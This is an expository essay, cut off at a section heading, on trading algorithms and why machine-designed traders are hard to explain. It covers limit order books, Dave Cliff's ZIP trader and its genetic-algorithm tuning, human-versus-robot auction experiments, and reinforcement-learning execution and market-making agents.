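# Trading algorithms designed by automated optimisation and the problem of explaining what they do

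## Trading algorithms, automated design and the warning of 2011

A trading algorithm, or trader for short, is a computer program that decides by itself when to buy or sell on a financial market, at what price and in what quantity. Some of these programs change their own behaviour as they trade. Some also came from a computer search through many candidate designs, so no person chose the details. In 2011 Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, warned that traders of this kind might be extremely hard to explain, and that markets full of them could be very hard to predict or control. The warning appeared in his part of *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*, a working paper for a UK government project.

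### How the market works

Most of the world's big financial markets run a continuous double auction. *Ergodic transition in a simple model of the continuous double auction* (2013) explains that the auction is "double" because the exchange collects orders from both buyers and sellers, and "continuous" because traders may send an order at any time during the trading day. The usual order is a limit order, which gives a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody is willing to trade at that price yet, the order waits in the limit order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders. More than half of the world's financial markets use an electronic limit order book, according to *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015).

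Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this at 10:04 in the morning:

| Side | Price | Shares | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | £10.05 | 300 | 10:01 |
| Offer to sell | £10.02 | 400 | 10:03 |
| Bid to buy | £9.98 | 300 | 10:00 |
| Bid to buy | £9.98 | 200 | 10:02 |
| Bid to buy | £9.95 | 500 | 10:01 |

The best bid is £9.98 and the best offer is £10.02. The four-pence gap between them is the spread, and the halfway point, £10.00, is the mid-price. Somebody then sends an order to buy 600 shares at no more than £10.05. The exchange matches it with the cheapest offer first: 400 shares at £10.02, then 200 at £10.05, for an average of £10.03. Trades happen at the price of the order that was already waiting, as Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka (2010) point out in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, so the buyer pays no extra on the first 400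 shares for being willing to go up to £10.05. This one order has raised the best offer to £10.05 and the mid-price by one and a half pence.

Next, someone sells 400 shares at £9.98, where two bids are waiting. The older bid gets all 300 of its shares and the newer one gets the remaining 100, because orders at the same price fill in order of arrival.

The exchange's own role is mechanical. *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022) contains a proof that this priority rule, together with two other properties, allows only one outcome for any stream of orders. When such a market does something puzzling and its software is working correctly, the place to look for an explanation is the orders that traders sent.

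The people or firms behind those orders each have a price limit. Suppose four buyers each want one unit of a good and would pay at most £13, £11, £10 and £7, while four sellers each have one unit and would accept no less than £6, £8, £10 and £12. At a price of £9, three buyers want to trade but only two sellers do. At £11, two buyers and three sellers want to trade. At £10 there are three of each, so £10 is the equilibrium price, at which the quantity buyers want equals the quantity sellers offer.

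Nobody in the auction can look this number up, because the limits are private. The buyer who would pay up to £13 has no reason to bid £13. She might bid £8 and wait, at the risk that someone else takes the deal first. The designer of a trading algorithm has to work out how far to hold out and how fast to give way.

### Executing a decision and making one

The 600-share order above pushed the price up for its own sender. Traders call this effect market impact, and it is expensive for a fund with a million shares to sell. *Technology trends in the financial markets* (Cliff, Brown and Treleaven, 2011) traces algorithmic trading back to attempts to reduce it. After a person decided to sell, a program cut the sale into pieces and sent them to the market gradually.

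Their example is a sale of 999,999 shares between noon and three o'clock. The simplest program, a "salami slicer", sells 333,333 shares at one, at two and at three. If the rest of the market is trading only 650,000 shares, each sale adds more than 50% to the volume, and the price will probably drop. If the rest of the market is trading seven million, each sale adds less than 5% and could safely have been bigger. A better program therefore predicts the volume from past trading and sells in proportion to it. With forecasts of three, four and six million shares for the three hours, it sells 23%, 31% and 46% of the total. Neither program includes any test of whether selling is a good idea.

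Other programs also decide whether to buy or sell. In *The evolution of algorithmic classes*, another review for the same project, Lajos Gergely Gyurkó (2011) separates "algorithmic execution", which starts once a person or another system has decided to buy or sell, from "systematic trading", in which computers both make the decision and carry it out. Pairs trading is an old example of systematic trading. The program watches two shares whose prices usually move together. When the prices drift apart, it buys the share that has become cheap and sells the other, on the assumption that the gap will close.

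The difference affects what has to be explained. If an execution program sells a million shares, it does so because the fund manager told it to, and only the timing, prices and sizes of the slices need explaining. If a systematic trading program sells them, the decision to sell must also be explained by how the program works. The term "trading algorithm" covers both kinds of program, as did the forecasts of 2011.

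### Two loops

A trader is adaptive if it changes its own behaviour in response to market events while it trades. In the mid-1980s, firms ran programs that sold a share whenever its price fell below a set trigger. Cliff, Brown and Treleaven compare the intelligence of these programs to that of a thermostat. Such a program reacts to every price but is not adaptive, because its rule stays the same and a given price always produces the same order. An adaptive trader's orders also depend on what has happened to it. If its offers at £10.02 keep finding no buyer, it may start offering at £10.01, so it may send different orders on Monday and Tuesday even if the order book is the same.

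Automated optimisation is a computer search through many candidate designs for the one that scores best on a stated objective, such as average profit in a set of trial markets. The search space is the set of all designs the search can produce. Cliff, Brown and Treleaven picture a trader with a few control knobs, each running from 0.0 to 1.0. With three knobs, the best settings might be (0.2, 0.8, 0.7) in today's market and (0.3, 1.0, 0.2) in a different one. If each knob moves in steps of a tenth, three knobs give 1,331 possible designs, and a computer can try them all. Ten knobs give about 26 billion, so the optimiser tries a sample, keeps the designs that score well and looks for improvements on them.

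A little notation keeps the two processes apart. Write $\theta$ for the trader's design, $x_t$ for what it observes at time $t$, and $s_t$ for whatever it has retained from earlier events. Then its order $a_t$ and its adaptation are

$$a_t = f(x_t, s_t; \theta), \qquad s_{t+1} = g(x_t, s_t; \theta),$$

and the optimiser looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta),$$

where $\Theta$ is the search space and $J$ is the objective. The trader's loop turns at every market event. It changes $s$ and leaves $\theta$ alone. The optimiser's loop turns beforehand, and it changes $\theta$. It is also much the more expensive of the two, because scoring a single candidate means running that candidate through a whole trial market, and the search may need to score thousands.

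A trader can have either loop without the other, or neither, like the salami slicer. ZIP, an adaptive trader that Cliff invented in the 1990s, learns from the bids and offers around it, but a person can set its parameters by hand. Conversely, someone could have a computer test ten thousand triggers for one of the thermostat programs on last year's prices, then install the best one. A search would have chosen that design, but the program would learn nothing while running. The warning of 2011 is about traders with both loops.

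Each loop makes explanation difficult in a different way. Explaining one order from an adaptive trader requires knowing the trader's history up to that point. When an optimiser chose a setting, there may be no designer's reason for it, only the fact that it scored best.

(In practice the line can blur. A firm might run its search again every night and install a new $\theta$ each morning, and the forecast below does expect machines to go on tuning traders after designing them.)

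### The forecast

The warning came out of a project called Foresight, which the UK's Government Office for Science ran and the Treasury sponsored. It involved 150 experts from more than 20 countries, according to Foresight's page *Future of computer trading* (2012). Cliff's contribution to the working paper draws heavily on a longer review he wrote with Brown and Treleaven, which contains most of the reasoning.

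Most trading algorithms in 2011 were simple and did very little learning beyond keeping their statistical models up to date. Cliff, Brown and Treleaven expected the next decade to bring algorithms that learn from their own successes and failures in the market. They argued that more sophisticated algorithms take more work to maintain and tune, and that people are slow, costly and prone to error at this work. They therefore expected machines to take over both the tuning and the design. Instead of employing people to write trading algorithms, firms would "hire programmers to write the computer systems that design the new algorithms".

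Cloud computing, the renting of remote computers by the hour, made this affordable. The working paper puts the cost of the computing power for automated design at a few thousand dollars in rent, where a firm would once have spent millions on its own data centre. A rented computer far from the exchange is useless for high-speed trading because its orders arrive too late, but a search for good designs doesn't need that speed and can run anywhere. The three reviewers therefore expected the cloud to change how firms design trading algorithms much more than how they trade. The finished designs would run on specialised chips beside the exchange's machines.

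### The warning and its four claims

Cliff's working paper warns in one sentence that machine-designed algorithms may be hard to explain, a problem the review's section on them doesn't mention. Because the new algorithms will have "little or no human involvement in their design and refinement", Cliff writes, the behaviour of any one of them "may be extremely difficult to understand or explain", and the dynamics of markets full of them "could be very difficult to predict or control".

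There are four claims in that sentence:

1. People will have little or no part in designing these traders.
2. The behaviour of a single trader will be hard to explain.
3. A market full of such traders will be hard to predict.
4. Such a market will be hard to control.

Cliff ties them together with a "because", and the ties are looser than they look.

How much human work went into designing an algorithm is at best a rough guide to how well anyone can explain it, so an algorithm without a human designer may still be explainable. An automated search over three parameters returns three numbers, which go into a program that somebody wrote and can still read. People can also write programs by hand that nobody can follow. Even on Cliff's own account, it is doubtful that the human role would shrink to nothing, since somebody has to write the system that does the designing, and he allows in his conclusion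 that demand for developers of algorithms may rise.

The inference from one trader to the market is weaker still, as the thermostat programs show. Anyone could explain one of them in a sentence, yet Cliff, Brown and Treleaven recount that many observers put part of the blame for the crash of October 1987 on them. In their account, falling prices set off some programs, whose sales pushed prices lower and set off more programs. Understanding each program was not enough to predict what many of them, belonging to different owners, would do together. In the opening paper of the same working paper, Jean-Pierre Zigrand, Cliff and Terrence Hendershott give a more general reason. Long-run prediction is impossible in some complex systems because no observer can know the key quantities accurately enough. That holds whoever or whatever designed the parts. Cliff also thought that the markets of 2011,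 with their mixture of people and fairly simple programs, were already poorly understood, so machine-designed traders would at most make an existing problem worse.

A trader's orders can also be controlled without being explained. By 2011 a London firm, Fixnetix, was selling a chip that runs the checks regulators require before an order goes to the exchange, within a few millionths of a second. Such a check can stop a forbidden order without any explanation of why the trader produced it. It controls only one trader's orders, though, and keeping a whole market in order is a bigger task.

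### What kind of statement the warning is

The warning is a forecast by a named academic, though people sometimes describe it as a finding of the British government. John Beddington, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his introduction to the working paper that its contents were the independent views of academics and did not represent the government's position. Finextra's *Robot traders set to oust humans from the trading floor*, a trade-press report on the release, also includes the caveat that these were not Foresight's own conclusions.

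The forecasters hedged, too. Cliff, Brown and Treleaven were deliberately vague about dates. They thought their picture was technically achievable within about five years and more likely to take up to ten, since politics and budgets would slow it down. In 2011 the use of optimisers to design adaptive traders was common in academic research, and Cliff said only that its use in finance looked set to grow. (Kevin Houstoun, one of the project's lead experts, judged in 2023 that its expectations about computers, clouds and artificial intelligence had largely proved right, according to the Systemic Risk Centre's account of a reunion of contributors.)

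The claim that machine-designed traders would be hard to explain had little support in 2011. Cliff cites no study for it. An earlier passage in his paper makes much the same point. It credits "recent academic research", without naming any, with the prediction that coming traders would be adaptive and machine-designed, and then infers with a "therefore" that they would be difficult to explain. The sentence just before refers the reader to Gyurkó's review, but Gyurkó does not discuss whether machine-designed traders are hard to explain. He comes closest when he remarks that firms still needed better ways to monitor the risk from several "black box strategies" interacting.

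## How the ZIP trader learns and how a genetic algorithm sets its parameters

Cliff's ZIP trader learns as it trades, and a genetic algorithm sets its parameters. It is unusually well documented. Cliff published its rules, its code, the genetic algorithm search, and his later attempt to work out what the search had found.

ZIP stands for Zero-Intelligence Plus. In 1993 two economists, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, filled a simulated double auction with "zero-intelligence" programs, which quoted random prices and followed one rule, never to trade at a loss. Prices moved towards equilibrium much as they do among people. Gode and Sunder concluded that much of the apparent intelligence came from the rules of the auction. Marco De Luca and colleagues report in Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (2011) that Cliff later showed mathematically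 that this result depended on the particular supply and demand Gode and Sunder had chosen. With other, quite ordinary combinations, the random traders settled on the wrong price.

Cliff meant ZIP to be the smallest addition that would cure this. It worked: in *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), groups of ZIP traders came significantly closer to human results than the random traders had. He wasn't thinking of finance at the time. He wanted traders for market-based control, in which programs buy and sell a scarce resource in order to share it out. (At the Xerox PARC laboratory, a system of this kind ran the air conditioning for 53 offices.)

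### How a ZIP trader sets its price

A ZIP trader has a limit price $\lambda$, the worst price it may accept, and a margin $\mu$, the profit it holds out for. According to Cliff (2006), in *ZIP60*, the price $p$ that it quotes is

$$p = \lambda(1+\mu) \text{ for a seller}, \qquad p = \lambda(1-\mu) \text{ for a buyer}.$$

A seller with a limit of 100 and a margin of 0.20 quotes 120, and a buyer with a limit of 130 and the same margin quotes 104. Whoever wants the goods bought or sold sets the limit, and the trader learns by adjusting its margin.

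Cliff's simulated markets have no order book, and the traders respond only to the latest quote. The simulation picks a trader at random, and that trader announces its price. Anyone on the other side whose own price meets it can accept, and if several can, one of them gets the deal at random. Then every trader, including those that took no part, checks whether to change its margin. For sellers the rules are these:

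| What has just happened | Which sellers respond | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accepted a bid or an offer | All those asking that price or less | Raise |
| Someone accepted a bid | Those with goods left, asking that price or more | Lower |
| Nobody accepted an offer | Those with goods left, asking that price or more | Lower |

A seller asking 105 when a deal takes place at 110 could have charged more, so it raises its margin. A seller asking 120 lowers its margin when another seller accepts a bid of 110, because it has lost a buyer to a cheaper rival. It also lowers its margin when no buyer accepts an offer of 115, since 120 is even less likely to be accepted. The buyers' rules mirror these. Cliff arrived at the rules by introspection followed by some trial and error, which left a small inconsistency. A seller asking 120 does nothing when a buyer accepts a rival's *offer* of 110, although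 it has lost a sale in that case too.

Those rules settle the direction of the change. For the size of it Cliff borrowed the Widrow-Hoff rule, a long-established piece of machine learning that moves a number a fixed fraction of the way towards a target. The fraction is the learning rate $\beta$. Leaving random noise aside, the target is the last quoted price $q$, so the step is

$$\Delta = \beta\,(q - p).$$

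Suppose the seller asking 120 sees another seller accept a bid of 110. With a learning rate of 0.3, the step is $0.3 \times (110-120) = -3$, so the seller's next quote is 117. The limit is still 100, so the margin falls from 0.20 to 0.17. Each deal at 110 closes 30% of the remaining gap between the quote and 110, so a second would bring the quote to 114.9 and a third to 113.43.

Two refinements complicate the arithmetic. One is momentum, written $\gamma$, which blends each new step with the step before it:

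$$\Gamma_{\text{new}} = \gamma\,\Gamma_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,\Delta.$$

With a momentum of 0.5 and no earlier step to carry over, the seller's price would fall by only 1.5, to 118.5. A trader with high momentum reacts less to a single odd deal but takes longer to stop changing its price once it has started. The trader also adds noise to its target, setting it a small random amount below the last quote when its price is falling and above it when its price is rising. If the relative noise can reach 5%, a deal at 110 can give the seller a target anywhere between 104.5 and 110. A second, absolute noise term shifts the target a little further in the same direction.

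The program doesn't refer to the equilibrium price, but trading prices still reach it. When prices are above equilibrium, sellers outnumber buyers, and the sellers left with goods while others trade lower their margins. When prices are below equilibrium, some buyers are unable to trade, so they raise their bids.

A single quote is also easy to explain. In the notation used for the two loops, the margin and the last momentum step make up $s_t$, the part of the trader that changes as it trades. Anyone with the record of quotes, the trader's settings and its random draws can replay the arithmetic and work out how much each event moved its price. So an adaptive trader is not necessarily hard to explain, at least when its learning rule is this simple.

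### The eight parameters

Cliff sets a separate minimum and range for the learning rate, the momentum and the starting margin, and each trader draws its own values at random from the resulting intervals. With a minimum of 0.1 and a range of 0.4, for example, learning rates fall between 0.1 and 0.5. These three minimums and three ranges are six of the eight parameters. The other two are the maximum absolute and relative noise, which are the same for every trader in the market.

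One set of eight numbers therefore describes a population of slightly different traders. In 1997 Cliff chose the numbers by hand, using what he called educated guesses. From 1998 he used a genetic algorithm, which found settings clearly better than his own.

### The genetic algorithm, step by step

A genetic algorithm keeps the better candidates of each generation, recombines them and mutates them. Here each candidate, called a genome, is a list of eight numbers between 0 and 1. The search starts with 30 random genomes.

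**Evaluation.** The program fills a market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers whose settings it draws from the genome. Each has one unit to trade per "day", and the market runs for 18 days. After the sixth day and again after the twelfth, supply or demand (or both) changes without warning. The program scores each day by a measure that the economist Vernon Smith introduced in 1962:

$$\alpha = \frac{100}{P_0}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(p_k-P_0)^2},$$

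where $P_0$ is the equilibrium price and $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the prices of the day's deals. Three deals at 2.10, 1.95 and 2.05, when the equilibrium price is 2.00, give an $\alpha$ of about 3.5, meaning that prices were typically 3.5% off. The genome's score is an average over the 18 days, with extra weight on the first three days of each six-day stretch, so it favours traders that settle quickly. Lower is better. Luck affects any one run, so the program runs the whole thing 100 times and takes the mean.

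The program copies the best genome unchanged into the next generation. To fill the other 29 places, it selects parents through small random contests that better-ranked genomes are more likely to win.

In **crossover**, the program cuts two parents at the same point, or sometimes at two or more points, and joins pieces from each to make a child. If one parent begins (0.2, 0.8, 0.7) and the other (0.3, 1.0, 0.2), a cut after the first number can give a child that begins (0.2, 1.0, 0.2).

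The program mutates the child by adding a small random amount to every number. The limit on this amount is 0.05 in either direction in the first generation and falls to about 0.005 by the last. The child in our example might become (0.22, 0.97, 0.19). If a mutation takes a number above 1 or below 0, the program sets it back to that boundary.

The new generation then goes through the same steps. After 500 generations, the program has evaluated 15,000 genomes and simulated 27 million trading days. Different runs often produce different parameter values, so Cliff repeated each search 50 times from different random starting points. The ZIP60 paper reported on the best five.

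A learning rate survives the genetic algorithm's selection because the genomes containing it scored well, so a value that makes hardly any difference can also survive if the other values in its genome produced a high score.

### What the search rewarded

The score measures how close the market's prices came to equilibrium, not traders' profits. Every trader followed the same algorithm, with settings drawn from the same genome, so the score also doesn't measure how well they would do against other kinds of trader. In *Evolutionary Optimization of ZIP60*, Cliff (2006) left testing ZIP60 against other algorithms to later research.

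A bank would want something else from its trader, and it couldn't use this objective anyway. The experimenter can calculate the equilibrium price because they assigned the limit prices, but in a real market those are private.

Cliff also pointed out that the search tailors its best genome to the test markets, so that genome may do badly if the real market differs from them or changes while the search is still running. The 2006 work was a proof of concept, and he hoped eventually to have traders adjust the genome's parameters as they traded, which would have merged the two loops.

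Much of the design was also human work. Cliff wrote the pricing formula, the margin rules and the learning equations, chose the objective and built the test markets. The genetic algorithm set the values of eight parameters. The claim that people have "little or no" part in the design is therefore false for ZIP.

### From eight parameters to sixty

In *ZIP60*, published in a journal in 2009, Cliff gave the search many more parameters to set. Cliff argued that automatic optimisation removed the need to keep the parameters few enough to be "easily manageable or comprehensible by a human". Designers rarely give up comprehensibility so openly, and Cliff did so five years before the warning.

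He reached 60 parameters in stages. Buyers and sellers might do better with different settings, which makes two sets of eight, or 16. Raising a margin might need different settings from lowering it, which makes 32. But the rules lower a margin in two separate situations, so there are three cases for sellers and three for buyers. Six cases with eight parameters each make 48. Finally, he let the traders draw their own noise limits, which the whole market had previously shared. Each of the two limits now needs a minimum and a range, so each case has ten parameters, and the six cases have 60. The original eight-parameter version became "ZIP8".

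The extra parameters add almost no computation when the trader runs, since it only has to look up the row of numbers for the case it is in. Searching for their values took much more computation, and the study simulated more than 97 billion trading days.

Cliff tested ZIP60 on 18 sequences of market changes. His first search started from 30 random genomes with all sixty values free. ZIP60 scored 12.9% better than ZIP8 on average, but the standard deviation across the 18 sequences was also 12.9%, and in three sequences ZIP60 did significantly worse. Those three results are odd because every ZIP8 design is also a ZIP60 design, with the same values in all six cases and fixed noise limits. The search had therefore missed solutions in its search space that Cliff already knew to be good.

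His remedy was to let the search decide how many parameters to use. He added a gene for the number of distinct cases, which could be one, two, four or six. A one-case genome copies its values into all the cases and behaves like ZIP8. If this gene mutates to six, the copies start out identical and later mutations can pull them apart, and the more complicated genome lasts only if the differences improve its score. Here is how the three ways of starting compare:

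| Starting population | Average improvement on ZIP8 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All genomes with six cases | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| A random mixture | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| All genomes with one case | 14.0% | 5.7% |

Only the searches that began with one case beat ZIP8 in all 18 sequences. However, they differed only slightly from the searches that began with a mix, and the difference was not statistically significant in 17 of the 18 sequences.

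"It scored best" is a weaker explanation than it sounds, because it means only that the genome was the best of those this search tried. A search with a different starting point may find a better or worse one in the same space.

### What the designer found inside

Cliff then had to find out whether the sixty numbers in each winning genome were all necessary. Most might have been superfluous, in which case the search had simply found good ZIP8 traders and described them with more numbers.

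To check, he used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the next most spread-out direction, and so on. Each of the ten kinds of parameter, such as "minimum learning rate", has six values, one per case, so each genome gives a point in six dimensions for each kind. If the genomes were effectively ZIP8, the six values would be equal, and all the points would lie along one diagonal line.

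Across the 90 best genomes (five from each of the 18 sequences), the main direction of variation lay between 5 and 50 degrees away from the diagonal, so the search was using the extra freedom. That direction accounted for between 58% and 90% of the variation, depending on the kind of parameter.

The results changed when Cliff split the genomes by type of market. In two of the sequences, both supply and demand changed sharply at every shock. For the ten best genomes from those two, the parameters for starting margin, learning rate and momentum fell almost exactly on the diagonal. The main direction accounted for more than 98% of the variation and was on average about one degree from the diagonal. These parameters make up six of the ten kinds, so six numbers, each copied into all the cases, could replace 36 of the sixty. The other 24, which control the noise, also showed regularities, but less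 simple ones.

Those same two sequences are among the three in which the first search had done worse than ZIP8. The way each search starts may explain this. If the good designs for a market have most of their values equal across cases, a search that starts with sixty independent random numbers must make dozens of them match, whereas a search that starts from one case already has them matching. Cliff doesn't draw this connection, and ten genomes are only enough to suggest it.

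This is progress in understanding a machine-made design, and it took just a standard statistical technique. But the result is only a shorter description of the parameters. We learn that a seller in those markets can use the same learning rate for raising and lowering its margin, but not why that rate works or what a market of such traders will do when the next shock arrives. Cliff called it a sketchy proof of concept and left the full analysis for later.

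### The auctions that the search seemed to invent

In *Explorations in Evolutionary Design of Online Auction Market Mechanisms* (2003), Cliff let the genetic algorithm design the auction along with the traders by adding a ninth number to the ZIP8 genome, the probability that the next quote comes from a seller. At 0.5, buyers and sellers are equally likely to quote, as in the continuous double auction. At 0 only buyers quote, roughly as in a sale of paintings, and at 1 only sellers do, roughly as in a Dutch flower auction. As far as Cliff knew, nobody had ever run an auction at any other value.

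The search repeatedly converged on values in between. In one set of experiments, in which supply and demand changed once, the best runs settled at about 0.23, which meant sellers made roughly one quote in four. The score was about 3.85, compared with 4.05 for the ordinary double auction. Cliff pointed out that even a slight improvement could matter, because one-thousandth of the New York Stock Exchange's turnover in 2000 would have been more than $10 billion.

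He suspected overfitting from the start. When the test market never changed, the search produced something other than the double auction in all four experiments. Two of the winners were unfamiliar hybrids and two were one-sided auctions. When the market changed once, the search moved away from the double auction in 70% of the experiments, and when it changed twice, in 56%. Some of the evolved auctions were evidently adapted to the markets he had tested them on, and he conjectured that the ordinary double auction would be best when supply and demand were entirely unpredictable.

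The ZIP60 results then cast doubt on much of the remaining evidence for evolved auctions. The evolved auction had beaten the ordinary one in 12 of the 18 sequences with ZIP8 traders, but it did so in only four when the same kind of search used ZIP60 traders. As Cliff concluded, the earlier improvements most likely came from the simplicity of the ZIP8 traders rather than from a flaw in the double auction. ZIP8 uses the same settings for buying and selling, and a lopsided auction may have compensated for that. The question remains open, however, because Andrew Byde, a colleague at Hewlett-Packard, had applied a similar search to sealed-bid auctions and found unfamiliar designs that did well whatever kind of trader took part.

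This episode may be the most instructive part of the ZIP work for the question of explanation. Cliff had written the traders and the search and could look up every parameter and score, but he couldn't tell from these whether the result reflected a property of auctions or of ZIP8. He found out by replacing the traders and running the search again.

### ZIP against people

The ZIP traders described so far traded only with each other. The algorithm became famous through experiments at IBM, where Raj Das, James Hanson, Jeffrey Kephart and Gerald Tesauro put people and programs into the same double auction for the first time. They reported the results in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001).

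They ran six sessions, each with equal numbers of humans and robots. The robots used ZIP in two sessions and MGD in the other four. MGD is a more elaborate algorithm that uses recent quotes to estimate how likely traders are to accept each possible price, then picks the price with the highest expected gain. Both programs can act far faster than a person, so the team made the robots sleep between actions. In the fast sessions, they slept for about a second, but any new quote or trade woke them. In the one slow session, which used ZIP, they slept for about five seconds and only a trade could wake them.

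The robots outperformed the humans in all six sessions, averaging 102.6% efficiency against the humans' 87.6%. Efficiency is a trader's profit as a percentage of what it would have earned if every deal had taken place at the equilibrium price. It can exceed 100% when a trader gains at another's expense. The result surprised the IBM team because groups made up entirely of humans or entirely of robots had come close to perfect efficiency in earlier experiments. Prices in the mixed markets also stayed well away from equilibrium. The team suggested that the machines' superiority in such auctions could have a financial impact of billions of dollars a year.

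That is a lot to build on six sessions. ZIP's average was 103.0% and MGD's 102.3%, but ZIP's came from two sessions and MGD's from four, and Cliff thought the difference very unlikely to be significant. Nobody repeated the experiment for ten years, until De Luca and Cliff tested ZIP against people again in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux* (2011). In both their tests and IBM's, all the traders received their orders at once, at the start of each trading period, a convention that goes back to Smith's experiments of 1962. (The ranking of the algorithms has shifted several times since. Later in 2011 an algorithm called Adaptive-Aggressive, or AA, was on top, according to De Luca and Cliff, in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*.)

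In a further experiment in the Foresight review, De Luca, Charlotte Szostek, John Cartlidge and Cliff dropped that convention. Their market stayed open for twenty minutes, and each trader received a new order about every half-minute. Six humans traded against six robots in each of ten sessions. Some of the humans were finance professionals at a London trade conference, competing for an iPad, and the rest were postgraduates in Bristol. The robots ran either ZIP or AA.

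This time the humans were more efficient, averaging 0.95 against the robots' 0.90, a statistically significant difference. The robots earned more in only one of the five set-ups, students against fast AA robots, and then only marginally. The robots tended to trade within two seconds of receiving an order. People more often posted a price and waited, which worked well in a slow market.

Gradual orders may not have been the only reason the result reversed, because every session also differed from IBM's in other ways. All ten ran without breaks, and six used AA, an algorithm that IBM had not tested. People could also work on several orders at once, whereas the software gave a robot its next order only after it had finished the last. De Luca and colleagues warned that their timetable of orders might have produced the humans' success, and they declined to predict that people would beat these programs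 in real markets. They concluded that much of the robots' earlier advantage may have come from speed rather than the cleverness of the algorithms.

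## Newer design methods and the human part that remains

Cliff wrote the ZIP trader's rules himself, and the genetic algorithm only filled in their numbers. Newer methods leave more of the trader to the computer:

| Method | What the computer searches | What it scores | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Policies, usually the weights of a neural network | Reward collected while trading, mostly in a simulator | A network that chooses orders |
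| Program search | Formulas, programs or network weights | Profit or accuracy on simulated or past data | A trading signal or a trader |
| Language-model search | Source code | Results on past data | A program that people can read |

A ZIP trader can raise or lower its margin, but it can't start betting on a trend, because no setting of its parameters produces that behaviour. Van Oort, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets*, call this a fixed strategy, whereas a free-form strategy can move between kinds of behaviour and perhaps develop new ones. They add that fixed strategies tend to be easier to build and understand, so strategies found in a larger search space may be harder to explain.

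### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a trader, called the agent, by trial and error. The state is what the agent observes, such as the order book, its own holdings and the time left. The action is what it does next, and the reward is a number it receives afterwards. The policy, the rule that maps states to actions, is usually a neural network, which is a formula with hundreds to millions of adjustable weights. Training runs the agent through a market many times and adjusts the weights so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. In the notation of the two loops, the weights are the design $\theta$, and they usually stay fixed once training ends.

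This method suits carrying out large orders because the goal is easy to state. Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, trained an agent to execute a large order piece by piece in a simulated order book. Their network estimates the total future reward of each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The aim is to keep implementation shortfall small, meaning the gap between the order's value at the price when somebody decided to trade and the value it actually achieved. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, instead had their agent choose how to split the order between limit orders and market orders, which trade at once at the best available prices. Both agents beat standard execution methods in simulation, but they are still execution programs,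 descended from the salami slicer.

A market maker has a harder goal to write down. It quotes a bid and an offer at the same time and hopes to earn the spread between them. The danger is that it buys shares and the price falls before it can sell them. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for each step combines the cash from trades, the change in the value of the agent's holdings, and a penalty for holding anything at all:

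$$r_n = c_n + (p_{n+1}Q_{n+1} - p_nQ_n) - \gamma\,|Q_{n+1}|.$$

Here $c_n$ is the cash received (negative if the agent buys), $p_n$ is the mid-price, $Q_n$ is the number of shares held and $\gamma$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the penalty is half a penny per share, and the agent starts with no shares when the mid-price is £10.00:

| What happens | Cash | Change in value of holdings | Penalty | Reward |
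|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys 100 shares at £9.98 | −£998 | +£1,000 | £0.50 | +£1.50 |
| Nobody trades, and the mid-price falls to £9.95 | £0 | −£5 | £0.50 | −£5.50 |
| The agent sells 100 shares at £9.97 | +£997 | −£995 | £0 | +£2.00 |

The total is −£2.00. The agent lost £1 on its trades and another £1 in penalties.

Without the middle term, only cash and penalties remain, and the three rewards become −£998.50, −£0.50 and +£997. They still add up to −£2.00, so the best policy is the same as before, but they are much worse for training because they no longer assign gains and losses to the steps that caused them. Buying below the mid-price brings a large negative reward, while the fall in price, which caused the loss, hardly affects the reward until the agent sells.

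When the trading period ends, a market order sells whatever the agent holds above a set limit. Market impact makes a large leftover holding expensive to sell.

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) compares two agents that both earn reward from realised profit, one of which was also penalised during training for high inventory and low cash. The agent without the penalty went through long stretches in which its reward stayed at zero, probably because it had set its bid and offer where nobody would trade with it. The penalised agent often had to stop early at first, but went on to trade more and earn far more. The suggested reason is that the penalty steers the agent away from trades that would leave it short of cash or stuck with shares it can't sell. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that some penalty improves profit as well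 as limiting risk.

Such a penalty can take more than one form. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025), the agent gives up a fraction of its gain when the price moves in favour of its holdings, but there is no penalty when the price moves against them. In the example above, the fall to £9.95 would cost the agent only the £5 loss itself, but after a rise to £10.05 it would keep only part of the £5 gain. This discourages holding shares in the hope of a rise, whereas the half-penny charge discourages holding them for any reason. Both are "inventory penalties", and somebody has to choose one and set its size.

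An older system shows what happens when learning continues during trading. Dempster and Leemans (2004), in *An Automated FX Trading System Using Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, built a currency trader with three layers. The bottom layer recommends holding one currency or the other, and it adjusts its weights after every price change. The middle layer can block a trade, close a losing position or shut the system down. From time to time the top layer searches for better values of five parameters, including the learning rate and the stop-loss level. Its objective is

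$$U = a(1-\nu)\bar{R} - \nu\Sigma,$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average profit, $\Sigma$ compares the squares of the losses with the squares of the gains, $a$ is a constant and $\nu$ is the human trader's aversion to risk. The search is crude. It tries 15 random values for one parameter, keeps the best and goes on to the next.

Both loops therefore run while the system trades, which is roughly what Cliff still hoped to achieve with ZIP in 2006. People set $\nu$ and the loss that triggers a shutdown. Dempster and Leemans expected people to redesign the system after a shutdown and test it thoroughly before switching it back on.

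### Searching for traders and signals

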